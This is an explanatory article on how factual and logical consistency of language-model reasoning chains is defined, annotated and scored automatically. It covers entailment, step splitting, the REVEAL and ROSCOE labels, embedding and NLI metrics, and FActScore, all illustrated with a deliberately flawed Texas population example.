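# Factual and logical consistency scores for the multi-step reasoning of language models

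## What a consistency score of a reasoning chain measures

Large language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer a question. These steps, each usually a sentence or a line, form a reasoning chain, also known as a chain of thought. A consistency score is a number, most often between 0 and 1, that a program gives to a chain. A factual consistency score measures how well the steps agree with a source, which can be the question itself, a passage supplied with it, or evidence retrieved by a search. A logical consistency score measures how well each step agrees with the rest of the chain.

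People score chains because the final answer is a poor guide to the steps before it. A model can reach the right answer through a false fact or a bad inference, and a test that marks only answers will still give it full credit. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that had each solved 63.6% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics benchmark. A language model then graded the chains each model was most confident in, and the two models' scores differed by 16.5 points on a 100-point scale. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, also points out that people use chains for debugging, for teaching and inside software agents, where one wrong step can do harm even when the final answer is right.

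### The Texas and California chain

Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, introduced REVEAL, a dataset of model-written chains with human labels, and explained their labelling with a small example. The question is whether California or Texas has the bigger population. The chain, slightly shortened, runs:

1. Texas population is 39.53m.
2. California population is 39.24m.
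3. Thus Texas has a bigger population.
4. So the answer is Texas.

The Texas figure has one wrong digit. Texas had about 29.53m people in 2021 and California had 39.24m, so the correct answer is California. But step 3 does follow from the two figures given in the chain. Logicians call an inference valid when its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true, and Jacovi and colleagues therefore count step 3 as logically correct. A chain is sound when its inferences are valid and its premises are also true, so the Texas chain is valid throughout but unsound.

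Programs that score chains mostly use a related idea, entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Steps 1 and 2 together entail step 3. They contradict the sentence "California has more people than Texas", because the three cannot all be true. Step 1 alone neither entails nor contradicts step 2, because one state's population doesn't determine the other's. Such a pair is usually labelled "neutral". A natural language inference (NLI) model is a classifier that takes two texts and returns a probability for each label (entailment, contradiction and neutral). *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a suite of automatic scores for chains, uses only the probability of contradiction.

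An NLI model's output depends on the order of the two texts. The two figures entail that Texas is bigger, but "Texas is bigger" does not entail either figure. The output also depends on how much of the chain the model receives. Step 3 follows from the two figures together but from neither alone, so a program that feeds in one earlier step at a time should get "neutral" for a valid inference.

### Agreement with a source and agreement between steps

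The verdict on the Texas figure in step 1 depends on the source. The step is neutral against the question, which contains no figures, but an encyclopaedia paragraph with the figure 29.53m contradicts it. If the source is a web page with the same wrong digit, the step agrees with it perfectly but is still false. Factual consistency is thus a relation between a step and a particular text, and it coincides with truth only as far as that text is accurate and complete. Jacovi and colleagues build this into their labels by defining a step as "fully attributable" if all its information is correct "strictly according to the given source". Conversely, the California figure in step 2 is true, but the step is labelled "unsupported" if the search for evidence finds nothing about California.

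A reasoning chain is logically consistent in the weak sense if no step contradicts another, and in the strong sense if every inferred step follows from what came before. If step 3 read "Thus California has the longer coastline," the chain would be consistent only in the weak sense. The statement is true and contradicts no other step, but it does not follow from two population figures. Neither sense requires the population figures to follow from anything, because they are outside facts rather than inferences. For the same reason, Jacovi and colleagues had annotators take all outside facts as correct while judging the inferences.

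A chain's score depends heavily on which sense of consistency is used. *What Will Happen Next* (2026), a paper on predicting how emergencies unfold, defines factual consistency as the number of events that agree with a knowledge base, divided by the number of all events. Its logical consistency score is computed from adjacent pairs of events, each marked 1 if logically valid and 0 if not. If the same measures are applied to the steps of the Texas chain, with accurate figures in the knowledge base, only the California figure passes, so factual consistency is 1/4. The chain has three adjacent pairs. If "valid" means free of contradiction, all three pass and the share of valid pairs is 1. If it means that the later step follows from the earlier one, only the move from step 3 to step 4 passes, and the share is 1/3. That low figure is an artefact of checking only adjacent steps, because step 3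 depends on step 1 as well as step 2, and step 2 is not an inference.

Small changes to the chain can leave it with one of these properties but not another. The last step of each version in the table names the state in the final column.

| Steps 1 to 3 | Agrees with an accurate source | Free of contradiction | Step 3 follows | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas 39.53m; California 39.24m; thus Texas has more people | No | Yes | Yes | Texas (wrong) |
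| Texas 39.53m; California 39.24m; thus California has more people | No | No | No | California (right) |
| Texas 29.53m; California 39.24m; thus California has the longer coastline | Yes | Yes | No | California (right) |
| Texas 29.53m; California 39.24m; thus California has more people | Yes | Yes | Yes | California (right) |

Only the bottom chain is sound. The chain with an incorrect number and a faulty comparison gets the right answer because its two errors cancel out.

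### Four criteria for a step

Consistency is only one of the qualities we might want in a reasoning chain. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) sorts the criteria in use into four categories.

A reasoning step is factual if reliable sources support its factual content. Groundedness is a narrower form of factuality, which requires the step to be true according to the query, including any documents supplied with it. The wider form also covers facts that the query does not contain, such as the population of Texas.

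Validity is the absence of logical errors. Lee and Hockenmaier note that researchers use the term in both senses of logical consistency. Some call a step valid if earlier steps entail it, others if it "at least does not contradict them". In mathematics, researchers more often check whether the step is correct, for instance whether a calculation is right.

A step is coherent if the earlier steps supply what it needs. A step that adds 42 to 16 is incoherent if nothing before it explains where the 42 came from. A step can be valid but incoherent. If the question had supplied both population figures, an opening step of "Thus Texas has a bigger population" would follow from the question, but no earlier step would have set up the comparison. Judging coherence is partly a matter of taste, and annotators disagree about which steps a writer may skip.

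A step has utility if it helps reach the correct final answer. The step "Texas joined the United States in 1845" is true and contradicts nothing, but it doesn't help here.

Factual consistency scores measure groundedness when the source is the question or a supplied passage, and broader factuality when the source is retrieved evidence. Logical consistency scores measure validity and often some coherence, because many scoring methods treat coherence as a kind of validity. Neither score measures utility.

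Factual and logical errors are not always easy to separate. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of a chain that says Einstein died in 1955 and then places his death between 1960 and 1970, which could count as either a factual or a logical error. Similarly, step 3 of the Texas chain is false when checked against an encyclopaedia but correct when checked against the steps before it.

Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of agreement vary separately. Pathak and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade chains from nine open-weight models on four scales adapted from this taxonomy: faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. Faithfulness, coherence and utility had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with one another, but factuality correlated with them at only 0.35 to 0.61. This is a good reason to report factual and logical scores separately. The results are weaker evidence that coherence and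 utility are nearly the same property, because a single judge gave all four grades and had the correct answer in its prompt.

### One word, several meanings

A score's name is a poor guide to what it measures, because papers use terms such as "factuality" and "hallucination" differently. *ROSCOE* defines a factuality error as information about an object or named entity that does not match the input, and a hallucination as information that is absent from the problem statement and is irrelevant or wrong. The question about Texas contains no figures, so the false 39.53m is a hallucination in *ROSCOE* but a failure of factuality for Lee and Hockenmaier. If the question had contained the correct figure, *ROSCOE* would classify the same step as a factuality error. Lee and Hockenmaier also find that the most common definition of hallucination includes nonsense as well as departures from the source,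 so it covers both logical and factual faults, while other researchers use the word only for factual errors.

The meaning of "faithfulness" varies even more between papers. In *ROSCOE* it is the average similarity between each step and the closest sentence of the source. Pathak and colleagues use it for internal consistency without hidden shortcuts. In *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that work with images, it is measured as the share of steps that are factually correct. In *FACT-E* (2026), faithfulness is low when the links between steps are loose or mistaken, and "consistency" is low when the chain fails to solve the task. *Advancing Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Patil, 2025) pairs faithfulness with verifiability, meaning that a reader can check the steps independently and that they fit the final answer. If the *SPD-Faith Bench* measure were applied to text, the Texas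 chain would score 1/4 for faithfulness. It should score well on the *FACT-E* measure, since its steps are tightly linked.

The term "faithfulness" is best kept for whether a written chain reflects the process by which the model reached its answer, which is a different property from consistency. A model that compares figures for two states and answers "Texas" may have settled on that answer before it produced either figure. Comparing the steps with a source or with one another would not reveal this.

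Even the term "validity" is ambiguous. *Measuring AI Reasoning* explains it as whether a chain is "a sound line of reasoning", but logicians distinguish validity from soundness, which also requires true premises. Readers therefore need to check whether a false premise would have lowered a reported validity score.

### Agreement between runs and between questions

Some scores with "consistency" in their names do not examine the steps within a chain. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best known of these, self-consistency, which samples many chains for the same question and takes a majority vote on their final answers. It returns the answer a that maximises Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), where aᵢ is the final answer of chain i and 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. With 40 samples per question, the method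 raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

Agreement between runs can be a useful sign that an answer is right, but it doesn't score the chain, because the formula doesn't include the steps. If nine runs in ten repeat the false figure for Texas, nine in ten will answer "Texas", and the agreement is 90%. Confusingly, Golovneva and colleagues use the name Self-Consistency for a score that does compare the steps within one chain, and penalises any two that are likely to contradict each other. The Texas chain should do well on that score whatever the other runs produce.

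Other researchers compare a model's answers to different questions. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "logical consistency" only for agreement among such answers and agreement with a knowledge base. Its example is Macaw, a question-answering model that answered yes when asked whether a magpie is a bird and whether a bird has wings, but no when asked whether a magpie has wings. Patil also defines logical consistency across multiple queries.

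Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 questions and four logical rewordings of each, such as a double negation. Without extra reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but it got all five versions right for only 60.3% of the questions. The 60.3% figure measures accuracy as well as consistency, since a model that gave the same wrong answer five times would also fail. With high reasoning effort, the larger GPT-5.4 wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions about "all" and "some", which Gu and Chen attribute to excessive caution.

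*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) avoids that mixture. It counts a set of answers about one case as consistent if all of them could be true together, and it separately measures how many answers would have to change to make the set consistent. Suppose a user asks a model whether Texas has more people than California, and it answers yes, with the figure 39.53m in its chain. The next day the user asks whether California has more people than Texas, and the model again answers yes, this time with 29.53m. One answer has to change, but each chain could still get full marks if it were scored for logical consistency on its own.

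## Splitting a chain into steps and labelling them by hand

To score the steps of a chain, researchers must first decide where each step begins and ends. This is easy for the Texas chain, because each of its four short sentences can be treated as one step. Most chains are harder to divide. *TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping a model's reasoning early to save computation, notes that researchers have no agreed definition of a step.

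Where a chain is split can change its score. If a program joins the two population figures of the Texas chain into one step, the chain has three steps, and none of them agrees with an accurate source. Its factual score falls from 1/4 to 0, although the text is the same.

### Where to cut

Researchers usually split short chains about facts into sentences. Jacovi and colleagues used a standard sentence splitter for REVEAL, and Golovneva and colleagues split at the periods that end sentences. But a sentence can contain several claims. The REVEAL step "Windmill dunk is part of basketball, not hockey" contains two, and the evidence supported only the one about basketball. In mathematics, by contrast, one step often takes several sentences.

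For longer chains, most researchers cut at blank lines. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defends this as a common default that often matches the points where a solver moves to a new subgoal, but concedes that it has had little direct testing. A blank line can fall in the middle of a piece of code, a derivation or a list of cases, and some models rarely leave blank lines at all (Wang, Singh and colleagues, *Reasoning Jury*, 2026). Blank lines can also separate an explanation from its equation, so that a judge sees half a step at a time (*StepWiser*, 2025). Single line breaks are no better, because models use them to lay out formulas (*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, 2026).

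A small change to the rule removes many of these bad cuts. Wang and colleagues cut at a blank line only if the text before it ends with a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for labelling the parts of long chains, requires a full stop before the break and a capital letter after it.

Other programs look for words that tend to open a new step, such as "Wait", "So" or "Alternatively". The program in *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) cuts at blank lines, splits long paragraphs at sentence breaks next to such words, then merges any piece shorter than 12 words into the one before it. It always cuts the same text in the same way, but its settings suit long chains. It would turn the Texas chain into a single step, because each of its four sentences has fewer than 12 words.

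Keyword lists also have to be fitted to how each model writes. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compared how a keyword program and GPT-5 Mini split 545 chains that one model had written for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-5 Mini made the same cuts for 91.5% of the program's steps and divided another 8.4% further. These figures probably overstate the program's accuracy, because GPT-5 Mini supplied the reference cuts and had also helped to choose the keywords.

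A program can also split a chain into claims. Semantic role labelling finds each verb in a sentence and the phrases that go with it (who did what, to whom and when), and each such group can count as one claim. Lee and Hockenmaier list this technique among the remedies for steps of uneven size, and a set of scores called ReCEval uses it. It separates two facts that share a sentence, but it works badly on equations, since an equation written in symbols has no verb. A claim taken out of its sentence can also lose the "if" or "thus" that showed its place in the argument.

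Language models can divide a chain by meaning, but they are less predictable. Wang and colleagues warn that two runs may divide the same chain differently and that the model may alter the text. The prompt in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) requires that the pieces, joined in order, reproduce the original exactly, which a program can easily check. When Lee and colleagues gave models whole chains to divide, the models altered text and left some pieces longer than 10,000 characters. The researchers instead split chains into paragraphs by rule, had a model divide each paragraph, and used an alignment algorithm to match altered pieces to the original. The model still tended to cut more finely than people did. *StepWiser* avoids the problem by training the reasoning model to mark its own steps as it writes, but this doesn't help someone who has only the finished chain.

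Anyone who compares an automatic score with human labels should keep the step boundaries that the annotators saw, as Wang and colleagues did in their tests. If the program splits the chain itself, some of its steps will have no matching human label.

### Making a step stand alone

Even a well-cut step may not make sense without the steps around it. If step 2 of the Texas chain read "California's is 39.24m," a search engine given only this sentence would have no indication that the figure was a population. Decontextualisation means rewriting a sentence so that it makes sense alone, here as "California's population is 39.24m." Jacovi and colleagues used a model trained for this task, which replaces pronouns with names. They used the rewritten steps both to search for evidence and as input to the automatic verifiers that checked facts.

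A rewritten step can still lack details needed to check it. The step "Brown is a basketball player" kept "Brown" instead of "Jaylen Brown", and the search returned irrelevant paragraphs. Even a full name may not be enough, since "Westworld was directed by Jonathan Nolan" could refer to a film or a television series. A population figure is hard to check without a year. The model can also change too much. If it corrected 39.53m to 29.53m while rewriting the sentence, the error would disappear before anyone had checked it.

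### The questions in REVEAL

Jacovi and colleagues divided the labelling into two tasks that different people could do. In the first, an annotator reads the question and the whole chain, then answers three questions about each step.

The annotator first decides whether the step is relevant, meaning its information might help answer the question. An irrelevant step does not make the chain incorrect.

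Annotators then label each step by type. An attribution step brings in outside information that needs a source. A logic step only draws an inference from the question or from earlier steps. The Texas chain has two attribution steps, which give the figures, followed by two logic steps, which draw the conclusions. A third label, "both", covers a step such as "California has 39.24m people, so Texas is bigger," which states a fact and draws a conclusion from it.

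For any step that contains an inference, the annotator then judges whether the inference is correct. The formal definition uses the strong sense of logical consistency, but the questionnaire is worded more loosely. Annotators decide whether the inference is "consistent with the previous steps", although the answer options are "correct inference" and "incorrect inference". Some annotators may therefore have accepted a step merely because it contradicted nothing.

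The second task covers only the steps that need a source. Annotators compare each step with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs, and stop early if a paragraph fully supports or contradicts it. They label the step "partially attributable" if a paragraph supports all the important information but not every detail, and "unsupported" if something important lacks support but nothing contradicts it. With the correct figures as evidence, step 1 of the Texas chain is "contradictory" and step 2 is "fully attributable". In both tasks, annotators write a short justification of their choices.

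The rule that annotators take outside facts as true when they judge inferences keeps factual errors separate from logical ones. Without it, the wrong digit in step 1 would also make step 3 wrong, and the labels would no longer show where the chain had failed. The rule also makes the work easier. Checking a fact requires reading one paragraph closely, while checking an inference requires looking for gaps in the whole argument, and Jacovi and colleagues observed that these two ways of thinking can interfere with each other. Similarly, when annotators check the facts in a step labelled "both", they take its inferences as correct.

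An incorrect logic step, by contrast, leaves the correctness of the logic steps after it undefined. Jacovi and colleagues give no argument for this rule, but an altered Texas chain suggests why they needed it. Suppose that, after the same two figures, step 3 read "Thus California has a bigger population" and step 4 read "So the answer is California." Step 4 follows from step 3, but the figures in steps 1 and 2 imply the opposite answer. Marking step 4 correct would approve a conclusion that the figures contradict, and marking it incorrect would count one mistake twice. Annotators did find it hard to judge a step's inference separately from a bad one before it.

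Lee and colleagues handle such steps differently. They borrow a distinction between a direct error, which is a wrong step whose premises are all correct, and a propagated error, which is a step correctly inferred from a wrong one. Step 4 of the altered chain is then a propagated error. So is step 3 of the original Texas chain, because it rests on a false figure, although REVEAL labels it correct. A count of "incorrect steps" therefore means little unless it is clear which convention the annotators followed.

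### How far the annotators agreed

The main part of REVEAL contains 1,002 chains with 3,360 steps, written in answer to 704 questions. The questions come from four datasets, which cover general knowledge, combining facts, sport, and rough numerical estimates. Jacovi and colleagues used 13 annotators and collected five annotations per item for nearly all the data. Each step took five to ten minutes to annotate. If that is the time for one annotator, the main part alone took between 1,400 and 2,800 hours.

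To measure agreement they used Krippendorff's alpha, which is defined as

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

For labels with no natural order, Dₒ is the share of pairs of labels on the same step that differ. Dₑ is the share that would differ if the labels were shuffled at random among the steps. Alpha is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree as often as they would by chance.

In REVEAL, alpha was 0.49 for attribution and 0.46 for logic. Alpha can be low even when annotators usually agree, if one label is much more common than the others. Suppose that seven labels in eight are "correct" and the rest "incorrect". Two labels drawn at random then differ 22% of the time (2 × 7/8 × 1/8). With an alpha of 0.46, two annotators of the same step would differ about 12% of the time (0.54 × 22%). They would agree on almost nine steps in ten, but they would agree on nearly eight in ten by chance alone. Both values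 are still far below 0.8, the level that Lee and colleagues cite as highly reliable, and one person's label is weak evidence about a step.

If fewer than three of the five annotators agreed on a label for even one step, Jacovi and colleagues moved the whole chain to a separate set. This removed 18% of the chains, so the 1,002 that remain are the ones people found easier to judge.

The steps on which annotators disagreed show where the definitions are weak. Among the 199 contested attribution steps, the most common problem (26%) was background knowledge that only some annotators used, for example that an animal with prey is a predator. In 24%, annotators disagreed about the line between "partially attributable" and "unsupported". They also disagreed about rounding, such as whether a source with "7.55 billion" supports "around 7.5 billion". Among the 52 contested logic steps, 42% involved a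 calculation or unit conversion that was hard to verify, 31% an unclear reference or standard, and 29% an invalid inference earlier in the chain. A step could have more than one of these problems.

### Unsupported steps and false steps

In the main part of REVEAL, 77.3% of chains had at least one step that was not fully attributable, and 18.5% had a logically incorrect step. Only 200 of the 1,002 chains were correct throughout. The chains were generated by GPT-3 (text-davinci-003), Flan-PaLM-540B and Flan-UL2-20B, which date from 2022 and 2023, so little can be inferred from these rates about current models. These models did worse on facts than on inferences, while the automatic verifiers that Jacovi and colleagues tested did worse at judging the inferences.

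Annotators labelled 38.6% of the attribution steps "unsupported", meaning that the retrieved paragraphs were not enough to show whether the step was true or false. The 77.3% is therefore not a rate of false statements. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 unsupported steps, ten from each source dataset, and classed 19 as not factual and 21 as true.

Of the 21 true steps, 13 had relevant evidence, but connecting it to the claim took further knowledge or reasoning. One of these was that Deborah Estrin belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery, where the annotator had to know that "ACM" in the evidence meant the association. For another six, the search had found irrelevant paragraphs. The remaining two were the steps about the windmill dunk, which had evidence for only half of the sentence, and the basketball player called only "Brown".

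Jacovi and colleagues conclude that imperfect retrieval explains about half of the unsupported labels, but they attribute only seven of the 40 steps, including "Brown", to irrelevant evidence. The larger cause was the strict rule that a paragraph must support a claim on its own. A better search engine would help with that only if it found paragraphs that stated the claim outright.

Even the count of 19 is uncertain, because it combines steps that were plainly wrong, such as the claim that a dollar contains 10,000 pennies, with steps for which the researchers could find no evidence, such as a figure for the size of the average American yard. The sample is also small. Treated as a simple random sample, it is compatible with between about a third and two thirds of unsupported steps being true. Factual scores should therefore report "contradicted" and "unsupported" steps separately, because giving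 both a zero will penalise many true statements.

### ROSCOE's error types

REVEAL's questions sort steps into a few broad classes. Golovneva and colleagues instead defined nine error types based on the mistakes they saw in model-written chains. Five expert annotators then looked for these errors in 965 chains, most of them written by GPT-3, from five datasets. The examples in the table are variations on the Texas chain, and the last column gives the number of chains in which annotators found each error.

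| Error type | Example | Chains |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | The chain never gives California's population | 396 |
| Factuality | The question supplies 29.53m for Texas, but the step has 39.53m | 165 |
| Coherency | After the original figures, "Thus California has more people" | 159 |
| Redundancy | "Texas joined the United States in 1845" | 86 |
| Commonsense | "A million is a hundred thousand" | 85 |
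| Grammar | "Texas have a bigger population" | 31 |
| Hallucination | The question supplies no figures, and the step has 39.53m | 27 |
| Repetition | "Texas has 39.53m inhabitants", straight after step 1 | 10 |
| Arithmetic | "39.53 − 39.24 = 2.9" | 10 |

The most common fault by far was a missing step, found in 41% of the chains. Any method that scores the steps one at a time can miss this fault, since an absent step receives no score. In REVEAL, a gap shows up only if the next inference fails without the missing information.

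ROSCOE's coherency label covers both senses of logical consistency. Annotators were told to mark a step if its conclusion contradicted earlier statements or lacked enough support. A program that detects only contradictions can therefore miss errors that these labels count. For arithmetic, annotators judged each step in isolation and ignored mistakes carried over from earlier steps, much as REVEAL's annotators ignored false facts when they judged logic.

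The work was demanding in both projects. Golovneva and colleagues turned to experts after anonymous crowd workers were inaccurate, even though they were paid more than $30 an hour on average.

### Steps that cannot be right or wrong

The chains in REVEAL average 3.4 steps, and nearly every step asserts something. Reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before they answer, also make plans, express doubts, and try approaches that they then abandon. The reasoning model QwQ-32B averaged 456 steps per problem on AIME, a mathematics competition. At the lower end of REVEAL's pace, with five annotators, one such chain would take about 190 hours to label.

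ReasoningFlow is a labelling scheme for chains of this kind. Lee and colleagues treat most sentences as one step, but split a sentence if its parts have different functions. For example, they split "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" into an inference and a plan. They then give each step one of eight labels: planning, fact, reasoning, restatement, assumption, example, reflection or conclusion.

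Planning and reflection steps "cannot be erroneous by definition". If the Texas chain began with "Let me compare the two populations" and later included "That seems high," neither sentence would be valid or invalid. A program that scores them anyway distorts the result. If it gives both full marks, the share of correct facts in the Texas chain rises from 1/4 to 3/6, though the facts are unchanged. A program can also wrongly mark such steps as errors. When Lee and colleagues ran leading process reward models (models trained to give each step a score) on these chains, between 24% and 51% of the errors the models flagged were in planning or reflection steps.

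Assumptions also need separate treatment. In a proof by contradiction, the writer deliberately supposes something false and shows that it leads to an impossible result. The supposition would fail a factual check, and the contradiction would lower a logical consistency score, even if the proof is correct.

The scheme also labels the links between steps with 14 types, such as "infer", "verify" and "attack". In the Texas chain, step 3 would have an "infer" link from each of the two figures. A judge can then check the step against the premises it uses, which avoids the false alarm a program raises when it compares only adjacent steps.

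People can apply these labels consistently. On 31 chains labelled by hand, alpha was 0.89 for the type of step and 0.92 for the links. These values can't be compared fairly with REVEAL's, because the annotators were four of the paper's authors, who worked from chains already split into the same steps and labelled what each step did, not whether it was correct. Lee and colleagues used language models to label the other 1,260 chains. Against the human labels, the best model reached an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.87 for types but only 0.65 for links.

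The links made it possible to trace what became of each error. Across three reasoning models and two benchmarks, an average of 79.6% of the wrong steps had no connection to a final answer, usually because the model had corrected itself or changed its approach. Another 6.0% fed into a correct answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. These figures depend on a language model's judgement of which steps were wrong. When people checked 153 of the errors it had flagged, they confirmed 61%, found 19% partly justified and rejected 20%. Outcomes also varied by model. On AIME, 63% of the errors made by Qwen2.5-32B, an older model without this training, led to a wrong answer, compared with 7% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Two models can therefore make the same number of wrong steps but differ in how many of those steps lead to a wrong answer.

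## Scoring factual consistency against a source

Checking text by hand is too expensive for routine use. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) hired freelancers to check model-written biographies against Wikipedia, at a cost of $4 per biography. At that price, the 6,500 biographies they later scored automatically would have cost $26,000. An automatic check needs a source to compare the reasoning steps with and a rule for deciding whether each step agrees with it.

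### Choosing the source

The narrowest source is the question itself. A high score against it means the chain has not misused the facts it was given. In a school arithmetic problem, this covers most of the factual checking because the problem supplies the numbers. The Texas question supplies no facts to check against, so a high score there means very little.

When the source is a passage supplied with the question, a high score means that a reader who trusts the passage can trust the steps. However, a strict judge will lower the score for true facts from outside the passage. *FaithRL* (2026) trains models to reason from evidence. Its prompt allows the reasoning model to use "your own knowledge" as well as the references, but its judge gives a step 1 only if the evidence strictly supports it and 0 otherwise, so a true fact from the model's memory can score 0.

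Evaluators can use retrieved evidence to check facts that are in neither the question nor a supplied passage. The score then depends on the search as well as the chain, so a low score can mean either a false step or a bad search. Even within one encyclopaedia, evaluators have to choose which pages to check against. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) checked claims first against a single page, then with search results added, then with linked pages.

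A language-model judge that receives no source text uses its own memory as the source, so the score measures how far two models agree. In a study by Min and colleagues, people found support for 42.5% of the facts in biographies written by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. ChatGPT estimated 82.1% from memory and 47.6% when given retrieved passages. Current judges know far more than the ChatGPT of 2023, but memory is likely to be weakest on obscure subjects, where checking matters most. When ChatGPT wrote the biographies, the share of supported facts fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure.

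Even a judge that has the source passage can be influenced by memory. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) tests for this by having the model cite the spans of text behind each step. A verifier then estimates the probability that the text entails the step, once with the full text (p₁) and once with the cited spans blacked out (p₀). If the two are nearly equal, the cited text contributed little to the verdict. The method measures the difference in bits, as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p₁ from p₀, and compares it with the bits needed to justify the model's stated confidence. Suppose that for the California figure p₀ is 0.5 and p₁ is 0.9. The cited text contributes 0.53 bits, but a stated confidence of 0.95 would need 0.71, so the method flags the step as "under-budget".

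### Embedding similarity

An embedding model turns a sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, such that sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Golovneva and colleagues compare step hᵢ with every sentence sⱼ of the source and keep the highest cosine:

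αᵢ = [1 + maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, sⱼ)] / 2

The score for the chain is the mean of these alignments over its N steps, (1/N) Σᵢ αᵢ.

Suppose the source passage gives the true population of Texas, 29.53m, and the sentence stating it has an illustrative cosine similarity of 0.95 with step 1. The step's alignment is then (1 + 0.95)/2 = 0.975, although its population figure is ten million too high.

Similarity scores barely reflect the wrong number because the two sentences have the same subject and almost the same words. An embedding model compresses each sentence into one vector, and changing one digit barely changes the vector's direction. This is useful for a search engine, since someone looking for the population of Texas wants both sentences, but a factual check has to detect the changed digit. Golovneva and colleagues trained their embedding model further, using deliberately altered chains as examples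 that should end up far from the source. However, they embedded each chain as a whole during this training, and they suspected this made the model slightly worse at capturing the meaning of single sentences.

The formula also halves the differences between cosines, and a sentence whose cosine with the source is 0 still gets 0.5. If correcting the digit in step 1 raised the cosine from 0.95 to 0.99, the step's alignment would rise by 0.02 and the mean for the four-step chain by only 0.005. An ordinary change of wording could easily have a larger effect.

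No single threshold works for every dataset. For a related score that compares the whole chain with the source, Golovneva and colleagues found that a threshold of about 0.95 could pick out chains with repeated steps in one dataset, but would have flagged nearly every chain in another, including the unaltered ones.

*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) deals with drifting thresholds by setting the cut-off on labelled claims. It scores a claim c, made in answer to a question x, against a set of retrieved documents D:

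R(c) = max over d in D of [cos(x, d) · cos(c, d)]₊

The subscript + means that negative products become 0. A claim scores well if it resembles a document that also resembles the question. Calibration makes the threshold meaningful, but it can't distinguish a claim of 29.53m from one of 39.53m if both get nearly the same R. Similarity is better suited to spotting steps unrelated to the source, or to finding the sentence to check with a more exact method.

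### Contradiction and entailment

An NLI model can respond to a single digit, because its training rewards it for telling agreement from conflict. Golovneva and colleagues' source-consistency score uses the highest probability of contradiction between any step and any sentence of the source:

1 − maxᵢ maxⱼ p_contr(hᵢ, sⱼ)

If the model gives step 1 and the true figure a contradiction probability of 0.97 (again illustrative), the step scores 0.03. The whole chain can then score no higher than 0.03, on the reasoning that a contradiction anywhere undermines the argument. This rule also makes the score sensitive to errors in long texts. A chain of 20 steps and a passage of 50 sentences produce 1,000 pairs, and one false alarm among them is enough to give the whole chain a low score.

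A stricter rule would score each step by the highest probability that the source entails it. The table compares the methods, using illustrative values, for a source that contains only the sentence "Texas had a population of 29.53m in 2021."

| Step | Similarity | 1 − contradiction | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas population is 39.53m | 0.975 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Texas population is 29.53m | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
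| California population is 39.24m | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

The two NLI rules give the same result for Texas but different results for California, which the source does not mention. A rule based on contradiction passes any claim the source does not address, so a chain of invented facts can score close to 1. A rule based on entailment rejects such claims even when they are true.

The better rule depends on how complete the source is. If the source is only the question, an entailment rule would reject every fact that isn't in the question or implied by it, so it makes more sense to test for contradiction. If the source is evidence collected for each step, it is useful to know when a step lacks support.

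### Splitting text into atomic claims

A sentence can be partly right. In the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues studied, a sentence contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of sentences mixed supported with unsupported ones. FActScore therefore splits a text y into a set A of atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and reports the share that a knowledge source C supports:

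f(y) = (1/|A|) Σ 1[C supports a], summed over every a in A

The indicator 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers, so refusals do not lower the score.

The definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. The second assumption is the hardest to accept for a reasoning chain, because adding true but useless facts raises the chain's score. Suppose step 1 read "Texas, which borders Mexico and joined the United States in 1845, has 39.53m people." Two of its three claims are true, so it scores 2/3, although the only claim the argument uses is false.

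Min and colleagues designed the measure for biographies, in which nearly every sentence reports a fact. A reasoning chain also contains inferences, and anyone scoring it has to decide whether to count them as claims. The Texas chain scores 1/4, as before, if all four steps count, and 1/2 if only the two population figures do. Published FActScores usually don't cover the chain at all. *It's All Training* (2026), for example, has a judge model split and check the final response but excludes the reasoning. A high FActScore obtained this way is not evidence that the reasoning was factual.

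*ElementCheck* (2026) describes several successors to FActScore, most of which change how the claims are extracted or how the evidence is found:

- SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) has a language model split the text and run web searches for each fact.
- VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could verify, and leaves out opinions and advice.
- FaStFact works on larger chunks of text and skips the search when the judge is already confident. For those claims the source is the judge's memory.
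- DnDScore and VeriFact restore the context that a claim loses when it leaves its sentence.

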